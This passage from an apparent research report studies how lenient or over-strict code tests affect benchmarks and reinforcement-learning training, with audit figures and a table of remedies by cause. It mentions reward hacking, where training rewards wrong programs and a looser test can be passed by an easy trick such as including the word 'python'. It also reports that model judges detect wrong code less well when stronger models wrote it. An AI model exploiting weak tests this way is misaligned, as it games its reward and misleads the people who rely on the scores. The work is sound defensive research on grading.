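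The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the stricter ones, but models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out tasks, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75. Hardening the tests therefore made the training scores more accurate but improved the models little.

The additional tests also created new false rejections. An audit covered all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Only 47.6% were confirmed to be wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. In other cases, the additional tests had rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow or required one particular convention. Counting every new failure as a caught bug would have roughly doubled the true figure.

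The false acceptances were concentrated in a few tasks, and a small check before training could predict which ones. The model wrote 16 programs per task, and both sets of tests were run on them. Tasks where many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong were mostly the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the worst 18 test suites would remove about half of the false acceptances. A builder who has loosened a test can likewise run the old and new versions on a sample of programs and read those whose verdict changed.

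These results suggest that a little extra leniency may do limited harm, but they come from small models, short tasks and 400 training steps. In two other small models, the problem did not grow over 800 steps. The wrong programs also contained ordinary mistakes that the models already made before training. A looser test is much more dangerous if an easy trick can pass it, like the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

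In a separate part of the study, language models read programs without running them and tried to tell correct ones from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated a correct program above a wrong one about 89% of the time when small models had written the programs, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Another strong model did about as badly on the same programs, so favouritism towards its own code probably wasn't the main reason. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot by reading, which is a good reason to have the second judge run the code as well.

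### Which remedy to use

The best choice depends mostly on what caused the rejection, so diagnosis comes first. After any repair, the positive controls should pass and known-wrong programs should still fail.

| Cause | Benchmark, small budget | Benchmark, larger budget | Training, small budget | Training, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky test or overloaded machine | rerun the failed test | fix the cause and regrade saved programs | leave the attempt out if the grader crashed, otherwise rerun | isolate the tests from the training machines |
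| Decimals or formatting | fix the comparison rule and regrade | also test the rule on rewritten answers | fix the comparison rule | add a second judgement if many rejections are still mistaken |
| Several valid answers | drop the task and say so | write a checker | drop the task | have a model write checkers, and test them on varied correct programs |
| Over-specific test | report a second score without the task | repair the test or description, then have someone write a fresh solution | drop tasks that two models flag | have agents repair the tasks, and run wrong patches on the new tests |
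| Wrong expected answer | drop the task | correct the answer and regrade | drop the task | correct the answer; reweighting won't help |
| Unknown, and no model solves the task | keep the task and mark it as unchecked | inspect it by hand | drop it if a much stronger model also fails many times | have an agent inspect it, and keep it if it is merely hard |
| Random errors that nobody can trace | report the error rate with the score | recheck a sample of failures by hand | accept slower learning | estimate the error rate and try a correction |
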